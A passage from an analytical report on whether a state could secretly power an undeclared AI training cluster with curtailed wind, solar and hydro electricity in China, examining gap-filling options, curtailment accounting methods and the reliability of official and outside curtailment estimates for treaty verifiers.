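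The run took 14.6 hours, compared with 17.8 hours for a single site that never stopped. It used about 5% more electricity and produced a model that was almost as good. About 97% of the electricity use fell within the surplus periods. Starting up a site took around five minutes, and each round of averaging took almost two minutes of training time.

The prototype finished early because it had three times as many chips as the single site. Judging by their electricity use, its 12 chips were busy for a little over 40% of the run, so, as usual with intermittent power, it needed more chips to do the same work in the same time. Conditions were also favourable, because Wiesner and colleagues had picked regions with frequent surplus. A fourth region, Germany, had none during the run. They inferred the surplus from estimates of the carbon emissions that extra demand would cause and did not measure curtailment.

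Sites on different continents also get sun and wind at different times. A state hiding clusters within its own borders would benefit less from this, because neighbouring sites tend to have surplus at the same hours. China is wide enough to gain something from spreading out its sites, but the whole country is dark for much of the night.

The model was also small, with 561 million parameters. Training it on 12.8 billion tokens (pieces of text) takes about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP by the usual rule of thumb. The ceiling in the treaty draft is more than 20,000 times higher. Wiesner and colleagues expect the delays from starting sites and exchanging data to grow with model size. They cite earlier work in which widely separated sites trained models of up to 7 billion parameters as well as a single site could. The method therefore works in principle, but nobody has demonstrated it on intermittent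 power at the scale that would concern a verifier.

Other researchers have studied moving jobs to wherever power is available. In *Green Distributed AI Training* (2025), shifting training among small renewable-powered data centres cut the use of non-renewable electricity by more than half. Moving a job saved more energy than it used within minutes, so the main limit was transfer time. In the simulations in *Sustainable Grid through Distributed Data Centers* (2025), placing computing beside wind and solar plants could reduce curtailment, by an amount that depended partly on how flexible the users were. Both studies concern open, cooperative operators. A hidden programme could copy the methods, but it would need a good data connection at every remote site.

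### Filling the gaps

A state can keep its chips running when the surplus ends. The table compares four ways to handle the gaps in supply for a 130 MW cluster that has surplus power for a quarter of the year. The battery row covers only a single 12-hour gap.

| Method | Approximate cost | What it adds to the record |
|---|---|---|
| Batteries for 12 hours | 1.6 GWh of storage before losses; $550 million at 2016 prices | Battery purchases and hundreds of containers on the site |
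| Grid electricity | $51 million a year for 0.85 TWh | A large metered load whenever the surplus ends |
| Hydropower reservoir | Lost sales of up to 0.85 TWh a year | Lower deliveries from the dam than its water would allow |
| Pausing the work | $450 million a year in idle chips | Nothing |

Batteries suit gaps of a few hours. To run all day on a six-hour solar surplus, the cluster needs 18 hours of storage, or 2.3 GWh. At the $350 per kilowatt-hour that Yang and Chien assumed in 2016, this would cost about $820 million, less than a tenth of the price of 300,000 extra chips. Battery prices have fallen steeply since, so the advantage over buying extra chips is now larger. The plant would still need 520 MW of surplus during those six hours (130 MW for the chips and 390 MW to charge the batteries), plus some more to cover losses.

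Long gaps are much harder to cover with batteries. Yang and Chien found periods of up to 300 hours without surplus power in the Midwest. Running a 130 MW cluster through a 300-hour gap would take 39 GWh of storage, which would cost almost $14 billion at 2016 battery prices. Running it through Sichuan's dry season would take roughly 660 GWh, more than any battery could supply.

The best plan is probably to combine a few hours of storage with pauses in computing. In simulations by Chien and colleagues, five hours of storage raised the duty factor at the best sites to about 75%, even for a 32 MW load. At that duty factor, the violator in the earlier table would need about 133,000 H100s at six sites, instead of 333,000 at 14. More storage helped much less. Even with 50 hours of it, only three of about 200 wind farms could power a 4 MW load continuously.

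A satellite could easily see 1.6 GWh of batteries, which would fill more than 300 containers if each held 5 MWh. But the batteries would not necessarily reveal the site, because China now puts large batteries beside many wind and solar plants for ordinary reasons. *China Bets on Renewable Energy to Gain an AI Edge* (Liu, 2026) includes a photograph of turbines and a battery system that belong to a declared data-centre hub in Hohhot, Inner Mongolia.

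Grid electricity is by far the cheapest option, but it also leaves the clearest record. A wind farm normally takes only a little power from the grid. If its meter showed it drawing 130 MW on every calm night, the grid company would know that something large was operating there. But the state could order the company to keep quiet, and an outside verifier might never see the meter readings.

A cluster at one of China's large "clean-energy bases" could also switch to coal power whenever the wind dropped. *What does China's 15th 'five-year plan' for renewables mean for climate change?* (Patel and Liu, 2026) cites an estimate by the research organisation Global Energy Monitor that coal provides 42% of the electricity these bases send to other regions. But a state that can secretly supply 130 MW of coal power on calm days can also do so on windy days. The programme would then not depend on the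 surplus, which would save some fuel and reduce the amount of electricity the state had to hide.

Reservoirs can cover longer gaps than batteries. When wind power is plentiful, a dam can hold back water and use it later to run the cluster. This works only if the dam has substantial storage and the cluster is either at the dam or connected to it by a power line. In the dry season, the water would also have other uses, and the dam could not sell the electricity the cluster used, much as Bhutan's bitcoin mines reduced the country's electricity exports to India.

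China is also expanding pumped storage, which pumps water uphill when power is plentiful and releases it through turbines later. Patel and Liu report a target of 160 GW by 2030, up from 66 GW in 2025. Such a station could easily supply a 130 MW load overnight, but it usually buys and sells power through the grid's meters.

### Declared data centres on wind and solar power

Companies already supply AI data centres directly from wind and solar plants, and they advertise it. The best-documented case is in Zhongwei, a city in China's northwestern Ningxia region, where the state-owned power company China Datang has built a 500 MW solar farm. Four dedicated 110-kilovolt lines carry its output to data centres, bypassing the public grid, according to pv magazine's *China Datang brings online 500 MW solar farm* (2026). A 1,500 MW wind farm, due for completion in September 2026, is meant to supply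 the data centres after sunset, with help from batteries.

Xinhua's *China leverages green power to fuel computing boom* (2026) reports that a China Mobile facility in Zhongwei, whose work includes AI training, began drawing on the solar farm in May. A China Mobile engineer told Xinhua that renewable sources provide more than 80% of the facility's electricity. Solar panels alone could not supply that share to a building that runs all night, so much of it is presumably wind and solar power bought through the grid.

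Datang expects the data centres to use 2.29 TWh a year, an average of about 260 MW, or twice the load of 100,000 H100s. Its wind and solar farms should produce 4.3 TWh a year, almost double that, but the project still includes batteries and buying power from the market.

China's national planning targets help explain why. Patel and Liu report that the government wants to be able to rely on at least 11% of installed wind capacity and 6% of solar capacity in critical periods by 2030, with the help of on-site storage. At those rates, Datang's 2,000 MW would guarantee only about 195 MW, less than the data centres' average load. A state that wanted a firm 130 MW from wind alone would need almost 1,200 MW of turbines.

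Zhongwei therefore shows that AI computing can take a large part of its power directly from a desert solar farm, but not that such a site can do without the grid. Datang's plants should also produce about 2 TWh a year more than the data centres use, and most of this surplus will presumably go to the grid or be wasted. An undeclared cluster of 100,000 H100s would need little more than half of this surplus, and the private lines, substations and cooling equipment would already be in place. Inspectors visiting the declared buildings would have to check that no power line continued to an undeclared one.

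China Telecom has opened an AI data centre in the same city. According to Qazinform's *China launches first AI data center powered by 100% green electricity*, the centre is connected directly to renewable plants and needs only 15% more electricity than its computers consume, because its liquid cooling is efficient. The usual estimate of 130 MW for 100,000 H100s covers only the servers, so a whole site with the same overhead would draw about 150 MW.

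S&P Global's *Renewable energy curtailment offers a surplus opportunity for Texas data centers* (2026) calls direct connection to heavily curtailed wind and solar plants the most straightforward way for data centres to use their surplus. Next 10's *Curtail to Compute* (2026) makes a case for using solar power that California's congested transmission lines cannot carry. It projects that one major transmission route in the state will be congested for 84% of the year by 2039. A data centre there would get surplus solar power for less than 84% of the year, because the plants produce nothing at night.

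Existing American projects mostly keep a strong grid connection. Crusoe, the company building a data centre for OpenAI and Oracle in Abilene, Texas, has promoted the area's wind power, which is often curtailed. But Grid Status' *Hype or Hyperscale* notes that the site has its own substation on the 345-kilovolt network. It adds that anyone can test the claim about curtailed wind against data the Texas grid operator releases after 60 days. A verifier would find it much harder to test a similar claim in a country that keeps such data secret.

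Direct connections are about to become more common in China. A government plan for 2026 to 2030 encourages them for data centres, energy-intensive industries and exporters, according to The News International's *China pilots direct renewable-power links for AI data centers* (2026). AsiaOne reports that grid companies are less keen because they would lose sales and might not recover what they have spent on their lines. Pei considers aluminium smelters better customers for wind and solar farms than data centres because the smelters' peak demand is easier to predict.

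Hydrogen plants can also use wind and solar power. Patel and Liu report that China wants to make 2 million tonnes of hydrogen a year from renewable energy by 2030, eight times as much as in 2025. At a typical 50 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, this would take about 100 TWh of electricity a year, almost 90 times what a 100,000-H100 cluster would use. Many of these plants will probably stand beside wind and solar farms and draw large, uneven amounts of power over private lines. An undeclared cluster that ran only when power was plentiful would have a similar load, and a state could register it as a hydrogen plant.

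## How curtailment is calculated and what electricity statistics leave out

Because nobody can meter potential output, every curtailment figure combines a measurement with an estimate:

curtailment rate = (potential output − delivered output) ÷ potential output

China's energy regulator, the National Energy Administration (NEA), uses a slightly different formula in its 2018 rules for renewable energy statistics, dividing curtailed electricity by the sum of curtailed electricity and generation. A Guizhou Energy Bureau wind table for the first three quarters of 2017 shows the formula in use. Wind farms in the northeastern province of Jilin generated 6.3 TWh and curtailed 1.48 TWh, so the rate was 1.48 ÷ 7.78, or 19%.

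Analysts sometimes express the loss as a percentage of actual generation rather than potential output, which gives a higher figure. In *What drove China's historic drop in power-sector emissions?*, Myllyvirta and Qin estimate that wind and solar plants would have generated 13% more in 2025 without curtailment and other utilisation losses. As a share of potential output, the same loss is 13 ÷ 113, or 11.5%.

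The NEA's formula also gives a different curtailment rate when a plant has a customer behind the meter. In the earlier example of a wind farm that diverts 200 MWh to AI chips, the rate is 62.5% measured by grid deliveries but zero measured by generation.

The NEA's wind form records generation, grid deliveries and the plant's own use, which covers only electricity consumed in producing power. If the form were filled in accurately, the chips' 200 MWh would therefore be counted in generation but in neither of the other two figures. But the grid company fills in one form for all the wind farms in its area, so the gap would be hard to see in the regional total. The NEA's survey rules also reserve the generation data for internal use, so a foreign verifier would normally not see them.

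### Estimating potential output

An operator can estimate a wind farm's potential output by leaving a few turbines unrestricted. Suppose the control room orders a farm with 20 turbines of 5 MW each to cut its output. The operator lets two reference turbines run freely, and they average 4 MW each. Multiplying by 20 gives a potential output of 80 MW. If one of the other turbines is broken, the operator multiplies by 19 and gets 76 MW.

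The method works only if the reference turbines are typical, because turbines on a windy ridge would make the whole farm look more productive than it is. Engineers from Gansu's grid company and Shanghai Jiao Tong University studied the method with measured data in *Statistical analysis of measured data for calculation of curtailed wind power using modal machine method* (Ding, Lü, Cai and colleagues, 2016).

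Potential output can also be estimated by measuring the wind and looking up the output on a power curve, which gives a turbine's production at each wind speed. An online calculator from Japan's New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization (NEDO) does this for a whole year. It sorts wind speeds into 25 bands, each one metre per second wide, multiplies the hours in each band by the turbine's average output at those speeds, and adds up the results. NEDO warns that the total ignores losses in power lines, time out of service, and the slower wind behind other turbines. Anyone who used this total as potential output would count these losses as curtailment.

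Power curves also magnify errors in wind measurement. Until a turbine reaches full output, the power available to it rises with the cube of the wind speed, so a reading 5% too high implies almost 16% more power.

For solar plants, the operator can likewise leave some panels unrestricted and scale up their output, or calculate potential output from irradiance, the strength of the sunlight. Panels are rated at 1,000 watts of sunlight per square metre. At 800 watts, a 100 MW plant would ideally produce 80 MW. If heat reduces that by 7%, and dirt, wiring and electronics reduce the remainder by 10%, the plant's potential output is 67 MW.

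A small error in estimating potential output can produce a large error in curtailment. If a wind farm could have produced 80 MW and delivered 76 MW, it curtailed 5% of its potential output. An operator who overestimates that potential by 5%, at 84 MW, will report 9.5% curtailment. Random errors partly cancel out across many farms, but a bias built into the method does not. For a 5% error to be as large as the demand of a 130 MW computing cluster, the plants around it would need an average potential output of 2,600 MW, or almost 8,700 MW of turbines at a capacity factor of 30%.

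Plants and grid control centres can make these estimates every few minutes from their own instruments. Grid companies then report monthly and annual totals under the NEA's survey rules. The National New Energy Consumption Monitoring and Early Warning Center publishes each province's monthly utilisation rates.

Outsiders have to estimate total curtailment from weather data. Myllyvirta and Qin fitted a statistical model relating each province's monthly wind and solar output per unit of capacity in 2020–2023 to the weather at known plant locations. They then used the model to predict what the plants would have produced later without curtailment, and treated the shortfall in actual output as total curtailment. The model's baseline probably includes losses that went unreported in 2020–2023, which would make the estimate too low.

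Other errors would make the curtailment estimate too high. More frequent breakdowns or a shift to poorer sites would reduce output in ways the weather could not explain, and the model would count the difference as curtailment. If a wind farm powered a hidden cluster and reported only what it sent to the grid, the model would also count the cluster's electricity as curtailed.

### Losses that the official rate leaves out

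The edition of the NEA's survey rules that expired in July 2021 defines curtailed wind as electricity a farm could have produced but did not because of transmission limits, safe operation of the grid or similar factors. It excludes losses from faults in the farm's own turbines and refers to a trial method issued by an earlier regulator for the calculation. The official rate still has a narrow scope. *China's CO2 climbs 2% in early 2026* (Myllyvirta, 2026) explains that the rate counts only "system reasons" and leaves out some losses linked to market trading, grid-connection conditions and other "special" causes.

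A market loss might arise when a wind farm asks for a higher price than buyers will pay. China's rules on guaranteed purchases of renewable electricity divide a plant's deliveries into a guaranteed part, which market participants must buy, and a part that the plant sells in the market. If nobody buys the second part, the grid company may still take the electricity when its network has room. If the network has no room, the farm loses output because of both the lack of a buyer and the lack of network capacity, and officials could plausibly classify the loss under either cause.

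A connection loss might occur when a new plant is ready before its substation. The "special" category has no obvious boundary, so an outsider cannot tell how much the authorities put in it.

Two analysts could therefore correctly calculate different curtailment rates for the same wind farm. In the invented example below, the farm could have produced 24,000 MWh in a month but delivered 20,000 MWh.

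| Cause of the loss | Loss (MWh) | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission line full | 1,200 | Counted | Counted |
| No buyer at the farm's price | 1,800 | Left out | Counted |
| Work on the grid connection | 400 | Left out | Counted |
| Broken turbines | 600 | Left out | Left out |

Under the narrow definition, the curtailment rate is 1,200 ÷ 21,200, or 5.7%, and the farm's utilisation rate is 94.3%. Under the broad definition, the curtailment rate is 3,400 ÷ 23,400, or 14.5%. The narrow calculation leaves the excluded losses out of both the numerator and the denominator, as though the farm could never have produced that electricity.

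The losses excluded from official curtailment would suit a violator better than the counted ones. If a cluster used the 1,800 MWh that had no buyer, official curtailment would not fall, because it never included that energy. The farm's utilisation rate would also stay the same as long as it kept reporting 20,000 MWh of generation.

The NEA's survey rules cover solar curtailment only at utility-scale plants, the large installations built to supply the grid. For distributed solar, mostly panels on homes, factories and public buildings, they include a line for generation but none for curtailment. The curtailment formula is also ambiguous, because it divides curtailment at utility-scale plants by curtailment plus "actual solar generation" without specifying which plants' generation to count.

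If a grid company included rooftop output in the total used to calculate the curtailment rate, the rate would fall. Distributed solar supplied 41% of China's solar electricity in 2024, according to an explanatory note from the NEA. Including it would make a true rate of 10% at utility-scale plants appear as about 6%. The NEA probably means the total to cover only utility-scale plants, but a verifier would need to confirm this.

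### Counting spilled water

Hydropower spill is counted separately from curtailed wind and solar, although the Chinese government's 2017 plan to reduce wasted renewable electricity treats all three as one problem. The NEA's 2018 survey has forms for wind, solar, biomass and geothermal energy but none for hydropower, so figures for spill must come from other returns.

Spill takes less guesswork about the weather to calculate, because the water passes the dam. The operator estimates the flow through the gates from their opening and the water level. Each cubic metre per second falling 100 metres through a turbine with 90% efficiency would yield about 0.88 MW. The operator then has to decide which of the spilled water to count.

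Suppose a dam of that height has four turbines, each able to pass 250 cubic metres per second. Three run all day while the gates release another 400 cubic metres per second. The fourth turbine could have used only 250 of those 400, so the lost generation is 221 MW, or 5.3 gigawatt-hours (GWh) over the day. Counting all the released water would give 8.5 GWh, while counting only what the idle turbine could have used during eight hours of low demand at night would give 1.8 GWh.

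The last figure resembles Sichuan's "peak-shaving" spill. Totals for a river can also differ because they cover different dams. The NEA's survey rules distinguish between generation from plants that grid control centres direct and generation from all plants. A hydropower total that counted only centrally directed plants would leave out small stations that the control centres don't direct. Bitcoin miners in Yunnan bought power directly from small stations.

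A verifier estimating how much electricity a cluster could draw from a dam needs the figure limited by the capacity of the idle turbines, which is 5.3 GWh in the example.

### What general electricity statistics miss

Besides leaving out curtailed electricity, China's generation statistics miss some of the electricity that plants do produce. Monthly figures from the National Bureau of Statistics (NBS) cover only enterprises with annual revenue above RMB 20 million (roughly $2.8 million). According to *China Methodology* (2026), which explains how the energy research organisation Ember estimates Chinese generation, this threshold excludes most distributed solar. The NEA's explanatory note puts distributed solar output at 346.2 TWh in 2024, about 300 times what 100,000 H100s would use in a year.

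The set of enterprises above the threshold also grows, which makes the monthly figures inconsistent from year to year. Suppose the NBS reports 100 TWh for one July and 120 TWh for the next, but gives a growth rate of only 10%. The growth rate compares the same, more complete group of enterprises in both years, so the first July's figure should have been 120 ÷ 1.1, or about 109 TWh. Ember corrects earlier years this way. For the latest year, which can't yet be compared with a following year, it applies the average of past corrections.

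The corrected wind and solar figures are still too low, so Ember keeps their month-to-month pattern but scales them up to match more complete totals, including quarterly NEA figures that cover distributed solar. For the newest months, it projects the correction forward and checks the result against a China Electricity Council index. It assigns any remaining difference to solar.

To divide the missing solar output among provinces, Ember simulates each province's hourly output from its solar capacity and weather data. It uses the known locations of utility-scale plants and assumes that rooftop panels are where people live. It then subtracts curtailment using the official utilisation rates and allocates the missing generation in proportion to what remains, giving extra weight to small installations.

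These methods are sensible for studying China's energy supply, but they would be little help in finding a cluster. The calculation takes the official utilisation rates as given, so it cannot independently test them. It also forces the provincial figures to add up to the national total. If a solar plant hid 1 TWh of output from every source that Ember uses, the method could not recover it.

### Many small gaps and one large load

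The missing 346 TWh is spread over a very large number of roofs. The NEA's 2025 rules for distributed solar generally limit installations on ordinary commercial and public buildings to 6 MW. Large industrial sites may have up to 20 MW or 50 MW, depending on the voltage of their grid connection. The rules allow some owners to use all the electricity they generate.

Based on the NEA's figures for 2024, distributed panels have a capacity factor of about 13%. A 6 MW installation would therefore average 0.8 MW, enough to run about 600 H100s if the site could store daytime output for use at night. Supplying an average of 130 MW would take about 170 such sites, or 20 of the largest industrial ones. Unless the panels already produced a surplus, the factories below them would have to buy replacement electricity from the grid, and meters would record it.

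At an illustrative price of RMB 0.3 per kilowatt-hour, the owner of a single plant supplying 130 MW would earn about RMB 340 million a year from that electricity, 17 times the threshold for the monthly statistics. At that price, a generating company would cross the threshold with an average output of only 7.6 MW, enough for about 5,900 H100s. The coverage gap alone would therefore not hide a large cluster's power plant. The state would have to get the owner to supply the electricity for free, split the plant among many small companies, or file a false return.

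The NBS's energy reporting rules for 2025–26 have separate lists for energy that enterprises buy, use and store, and for energy that they produce and sell. If the records were honest, a statistician comparing production with sales would also notice a plant that produced much more than it sold. A power plant serving only an undeclared cluster might not appear in the grid company's records, since the model agreement for wind and solar plants under grid control applies to those that supply the public network. There would then be no grid deliveries or official curtailment to check its output against.

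A state could keep these records from a verifier without falsifying them. Both sets of reporting rules quote the Chinese law that requires statisticians to protect state secrets. Officials could record a military computing centre's consumption correctly, withhold the return and publish only a provincial total.

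## How far China's curtailment figures can be trusted

The best-known outside estimate of China's curtailment rate is almost three times the official one. The National Energy Administration (NEA) says that the country curtailed 8.6% of its solar output and 9.1% of its wind output in the first half of 2026. Qin, of the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA), and Shearer, of Global Energy Monitor (GEM), estimate a combined rate of 26.1% in *Built for backup, contracted to run* (2026). That is 360 TWh, 49% more than a year earlier. Their total includes reported curtailment and an estimate of unreported curtailment, according to CREA and GEM's *China wasted enough wind and solar to cover all new power demand* (2026).

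### The two series

The table combines official rates from several news reports with the outside estimate. The rates for 2023 come from Dialogue Earth's *Clean energy use data missing from gov release* (2024), and those for the first halves of 2024 and 2025 come from The Japan Times (2025). The January and February rates come from Energy Connects' *China's Wasting Too Much Renewable Power as Curtailments Rise* (2026), and the latest official rates come from Howe and Varadhan (2026) for Reuters.

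| Period | Solar, official | Wind, official | Both, CREA and GEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.0% | 2.7% | – |
| January–June 2024 | 3.0% | 3.9% | – |
| January–February 2025 | 6.1% | 6.2% | – |
| January–June 2025 | 5.7% | 6.6% | 19.7% |
| January–February 2026 | 9.2% | 8.5% | – |
| January–June 2026 | 8.6% | 9.1% | 26.1% |

Press reports disagree about curtailment rates in the first half of 2025. *China faces rising renewable energy curtailment* (samatharenigunta, 2025) and *As China's renewable capacity soars, utilisation lags, data show* (GAPP, 2025) both follow a Reuters story that gives 6.6% for solar and 5.7% for wind, the reverse of the rates in the table. Both also swap the rates for 2024. The NEA's own utilisation rate for solar, reported as 94% by pv magazine (2025) and in Solarbe Global's *NEA* (2025), shows that the table is right. Curtailment of 5.7% gives a utilisation rate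 of 94.3%, while 6.6% would give 93.4%, which rounds to 93%. The swap makes almost no difference to total curtailment, because wind and solar plants produced similar amounts of electricity in those six months.

Some of the variation within a year is seasonal. Guosheng Securities, a broker cited by Energy Connects, points to strong winter winds, shorter days and low industrial demand around the Lunar New Year.

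The official rates leave out most of the curtailment that CREA and GEM estimate. Wind and solar plants generated 1,250 TWh in the first half of 2026, up 9.3%, according to TechNode's *China's renewable energy generation surpasses 40% of total power output* (2026). If the official rates apply to all of that output, the plants curtailed about 120 TWh, up from about 75 TWh a year earlier. CREA and GEM's estimate rose from about 242 TWh to 360 TWh over the same period. Unreported curtailment was therefore about 240 TWh in the first half of 2026, twice the reported amount. Curtailment rose quickly in both series.

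### How the outside estimate works

The estimate comes from the weather model described earlier, which takes 2020–2023 as its baseline. The model is a regression, a formula fitted to past data. Its inputs are hourly wind speed, sunlight, temperature and humidity at the plants' locations.

Suppose the formula predicts a capacity factor of 30% for a province's 10,000 MW of wind farms in a windy March, meaning they produce 30% of what they would at full power all month. The farms report 22%. The shortfall is 595 GWh, or 27% of their predicted output. If the province reports a curtailment rate of 9%, that accounts for about 160 GWh. The analysts treat the other 435 GWh or so as unreported curtailment.

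The estimate is only partly independent of Chinese sources. The weather data come from American agencies and the plant locations from GEM, but the figures for actual output come from the China Electricity Council, the industry association. The method can reveal curtailment that officials fail to report if the Council's capacity and output figures are accurate.

Myllyvirta, who used the same approach for Carbon Brief, found that from 2022 to 2025 the average capacity factor fell by 19% for China's solar plants and by 10% for its wind farms. Reported curtailment explains only a quarter of the fall. Weather does not explain the rest, because nationally, average wind and sunshine conditions both improved over the period.

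Weather mattered more in the first quarter of 2026. The capacity factor of wind farms dropped from 27% to 22%, so 23% more wind capacity produced only 1% more electricity. Myllyvirta attributes about half of the drop in wind, and a quarter of the drop in solar, to the weather. China's clean electricity generation, including nuclear and hydropower, rose by 60 TWh from a year earlier, but would have risen by 170 TWh if capacity factors had been stable. If weather accounts for between a quarter and a half of the 110 TWh difference, other causes account for 55 to 83 TWh. The strongest evidence for other causes comes from January and February, when capacity factors fell even though conditions for both wind and solar were better than a year earlier.

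Capacity and output figures allow a cruder check without a weather model. pv magazine gives China's capacity in mid-2025 as 1,100 GW of solar and 573 GW of wind, and Sxcoal's *China renewable energy capacity, output rise in H1* gives 1,274 GW and 679 GW a year later. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, the average of capacity at the start and end of each half-year rose by about 25% for solar and 21% for wind. If the plants had produced as much per gigawatt as in the first half of 2025, they would have generated about 1,400 TWh in the first half of 2026, but they generated 1,250 TWh.

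Reported curtailment rose by only about 45 TWh, less than a third of this 150 TWh shortfall. Poor wind in the first quarter accounts for some of the remainder. The comparison uses only official data, so the gap can't simply be a product of CREA's regression. However, the comparison doesn't show how much curtailment was already unreported in 2025.

### What the 26.1% is a share of

If the 360 TWh curtailed is 26.1% of the total, the total is 1,379 TWh. By the usual definition, that total should be potential output, but official output plus 360 TWh is 1,610 TWh. The 2025 figures have the same mismatch. The table compares the totals implied by the published rates with three possible denominators.

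| Total, in TWh | January–June 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Implied by CREA and GEM's rates | 1,226 | 1,379 |
| Official output | 1,144 | 1,250 |
| Official output plus reported curtailment | 1,219 | 1,371 |
| Official output plus all estimated curtailment | 1,385 | 1,610 |

CREA most likely divided total curtailment by the sum of official output and reported curtailment. Its analysts calculate this sum as an intermediate step, and using it as the denominator reproduces its rates for both years to within rounding. The sum leaves out unreported curtailment, which makes the rate too high. On the usual definition, the same 360 TWh would be 22.4% of potential output, and the rate for the first half of 2025 would be 17.4%.

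The 26.1% could also be a true share of potential output but cover fewer plants. Those plants would then have delivered only 1,019 TWh in 2026 and 984 TWh in 2025. Leaving out distributed solar could produce a gap like this, but the numbers fit less well. If distributed panels kept their 2024 share of China's solar output, 41%, they would have produced about 229 TWh in the first half of 2025, more than the 159 TWh gap for that period.

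The 26.1% is also hard to reconcile with Myllyvirta and Qin's May 2026 estimate that wind and solar output in 2025 would have been 13% higher without losses. They also wrote that the lost electricity could have displaced 5% of coal-fired generation. That is about 270 TWh for the whole year, based on Qin and Shearer's figure of about 5,430 TWh for coal power delivered to the grid.

Qin and Shearer's rates imply 242 TWh of curtailment in the first half of 2025. That would leave only about 30 TWh for the second half, about 3% of potential output, which is below even the official rate for the first half. The two estimates must therefore differ in which losses they include or in how those losses were calculated.

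The two estimates would agree if the 13% covered only unreported curtailment. Adding reported curtailment of about 6% would bring the year's total to roughly 415 TWh and leave about 170 TWh for the second half, a plausible 13%. But Myllyvirta and Qin describe the 13% as the gain from eliminating curtailment and other losses, which doesn't fit this reading. They may instead have changed their method between May and August. Until CREA explains the difference, a verifier should treat 360 TWh as one estimate from a method still in development.

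CREA has also changed its assumption about curtailment. Its *中国能源与排放趋势* (July 2025), a monthly briefing on China's energy and emissions, reported that wind and solar output had grown by 27% in the first half of 2025. A footnote stated that this figure assumed no large rise in curtailment. A year later, CREA estimated that almost a fifth of the wind and solar electricity from those six months had been wasted.

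### Other explanations for the missing output

The model predicts potential output of 1,610 TWh, but the official figures imply only 1,371 TWh. If there were no unreported curtailment, the model's estimate would have to be about 17% too high. Several things besides curtailment could make plants produce less than the model predicts.

**Ageing and dirt.** Solar panels typically lose about half a percent of their output each year, and wind turbines also decline slowly. Over three years this might reduce output by 2%. The effect on China's average is probably smaller, because building so many new plants has made its fleet younger. Dust can reduce a desert solar plant's output by several percent, but it would affect the estimate only if panels had become dirtier since 2020–2023.

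**Poorer sites.** The model uses the weather where the plants are, so it should predict less output from a new wind farm in a calmer place. It can miss local differences, because global weather datasets average over many kilometres. It also leaves out the way turbines slow the wind for those behind them, a growing problem where developers crowd large wind farms together. Rooftop panels often face the wrong way or sit in shade. If utility-scale plants have a capacity factor of 16% and rooftops 13%, raising the rooftop share of capacity from 40% to 45% lowers the average capacity factor by only about 1%, from 14.8% to 14.65%.

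A new plant may enter the statistics before it produces much electricity. China added 212 GW of solar and 51 GW of wind in the first half of 2025, much of it in a rush in May. If every new plant entered the statistics a month before it started running, the model would have wrongly counted about 33 TWh as curtailment in that period. Additions fell to 72 GW of solar and 39 GW of wind in the first half of 2026, which would have reduced the error to about 15 TWh. But estimated curtailment rose by 118 TWh, so early counting can't explain the increase.

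**Errors in the model.** The regression uses only 48 monthly observations for each province, and Qin and Shearer publish no margin of error. If the model overpredicted output by 5% everywhere, it would overstate curtailment by about 80 TWh.

Unreported curtailment in the baseline years, 2020–2023, would make the estimate too low. Each percentage point missing from the baseline would lower the estimate for the first half of 2026 by about 16 TWh. Grids also tend to curtail most when the wind is strongest, so the model may underestimate how much electricity strong wind can produce.

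As a rough judgement, the errors that inflate the estimate might total 5–8% of predicted output, or 80 to 130 TWh. Subtracting them would leave curtailment of 230 to 280 TWh in the first half of 2026, still about twice the official amount, before any correction for the baseline years.

The regional pattern suggests that most of the missing output is real curtailment. Qin and Shearer estimate 12-month curtailment rates of around 15–30% in Inner Mongolia, Xinjiang, Qinghai, Gansu and Ningxia, which export power to other provinces. The rates are below 3% in the coastal provinces of Guangdong, Zhejiang and Jiangsu, and in neighbouring Anhui. If ageing equipment or a general fault in the model explained the missing output, there should be a similar shortfall on the coast. Crowded turbines and desert dust are harder to rule out, because their effects would also be worst in the north and west.

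But the same provincial rates are also a reason for caution. A national rate of 26.1% is close to the top of the range for the five exporting provinces, although several large provinces have hardly any curtailment. The five accounted for 46% of estimated curtailment in June, so more than half came from elsewhere. The national rate may be this high partly because curtailment was higher in the first half of 2026 than over the full 12 months, and partly because of the choice of denominator. Even so, some provinces outside the northwest would need very high rates for the figures to be consistent. Myllyvirta names Liaoning, in the northeast, as one of the three provinces with the largest weather-adjusted falls in the first quarter, and Myllyvirta and Qin report very high rates in Guangxi, in the south.

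### Ceilings, incentives and withdrawn data

Chinese officials have a reason to prefer low curtailment figures, because the government limits curtailment. In 2018 it required an average utilisation rate of 95% by 2020, which amounts to a curtailment ceiling of 5%. Solar utilisation fell to 93.4% in February 2024, its first time below 95% since 2020. In May the government allowed utilisation in some regions to fall to 90%, raising their curtailment ceiling to 10%.

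Sources differ on where the higher ceiling of 10% applies. Energy Connects says it covers energy-rich regions, Dialogue Earth says the policy did not specify the regions, and GAPP describes it as a national limit. On any of these readings, the official national rates of 8.6% and 9.1% are close to the highest the government tolerates anywhere.

A province with a low official rate can more easily argue that its grid has room for new wind and solar plants. Myllyvirta reports that the central government has asked for the pace of new large plants to match provinces' ability to balance their grids. Provincial officials also have some discretion to classify lost output as a market loss, which the official rate leaves out.

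The outside analysts, CREA and GEM, want China to stop guaranteeing sales for coal plants, and a high curtailment figure helps their case. But other researchers can obtain their main inputs and repeat the calculation if they suspect bias. Outsiders cannot check the NEA's rate this way because they don't have the data that individual plants report.

China has twice stopped publishing relevant data while the figures were getting worse. In the earlier case, the data were utilisation hours, a plant's output divided by its capacity. The NEA used to publish them for each energy source in its monthly releases, but on 28 June 2024 it gave only one figure for all sources combined. Dialogue Earth's report gives the date without a year, but it treats the 2023 utilisation rates as the latest annual ones and mentions the May policy that raised the ceiling, so the year must be 2024.

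In the last figures before the omission, for January to April 2024, wind farms averaged 789 hours of utilisation, down 77 hours (9%) from the same months of 2023, and solar plants averaged 373, down 42 hours (10%). A commentary on the Chinese social network WeChat, by the account Global Net-Zero, suggested that the NEA had left out the data because utilisation kept declining.

The NEA withdrew data for a second time in March 2026, when it stopped publishing monthly curtailment rates by province, according to Howe and Varadhan. Rates had come close to 10% in January and February. The NEA did not answer Reuters' request for comment, and officials may have had other reasons for both decisions.

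Outside checks are harder without the provincial rates. Analysts can still estimate total curtailment from weather data and the China Electricity Council's data, but they can no longer easily tell how much of it each province reports. CREA and GEM do not explain how they separated reported from unreported curtailment after the provincial series ended. The missing rates matter more to a verifier interested in one valley in Qinghai or one wind base in Inner Mongolia than to an analyst who needs only a national total.

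### Narrow definition, missing data or falsification

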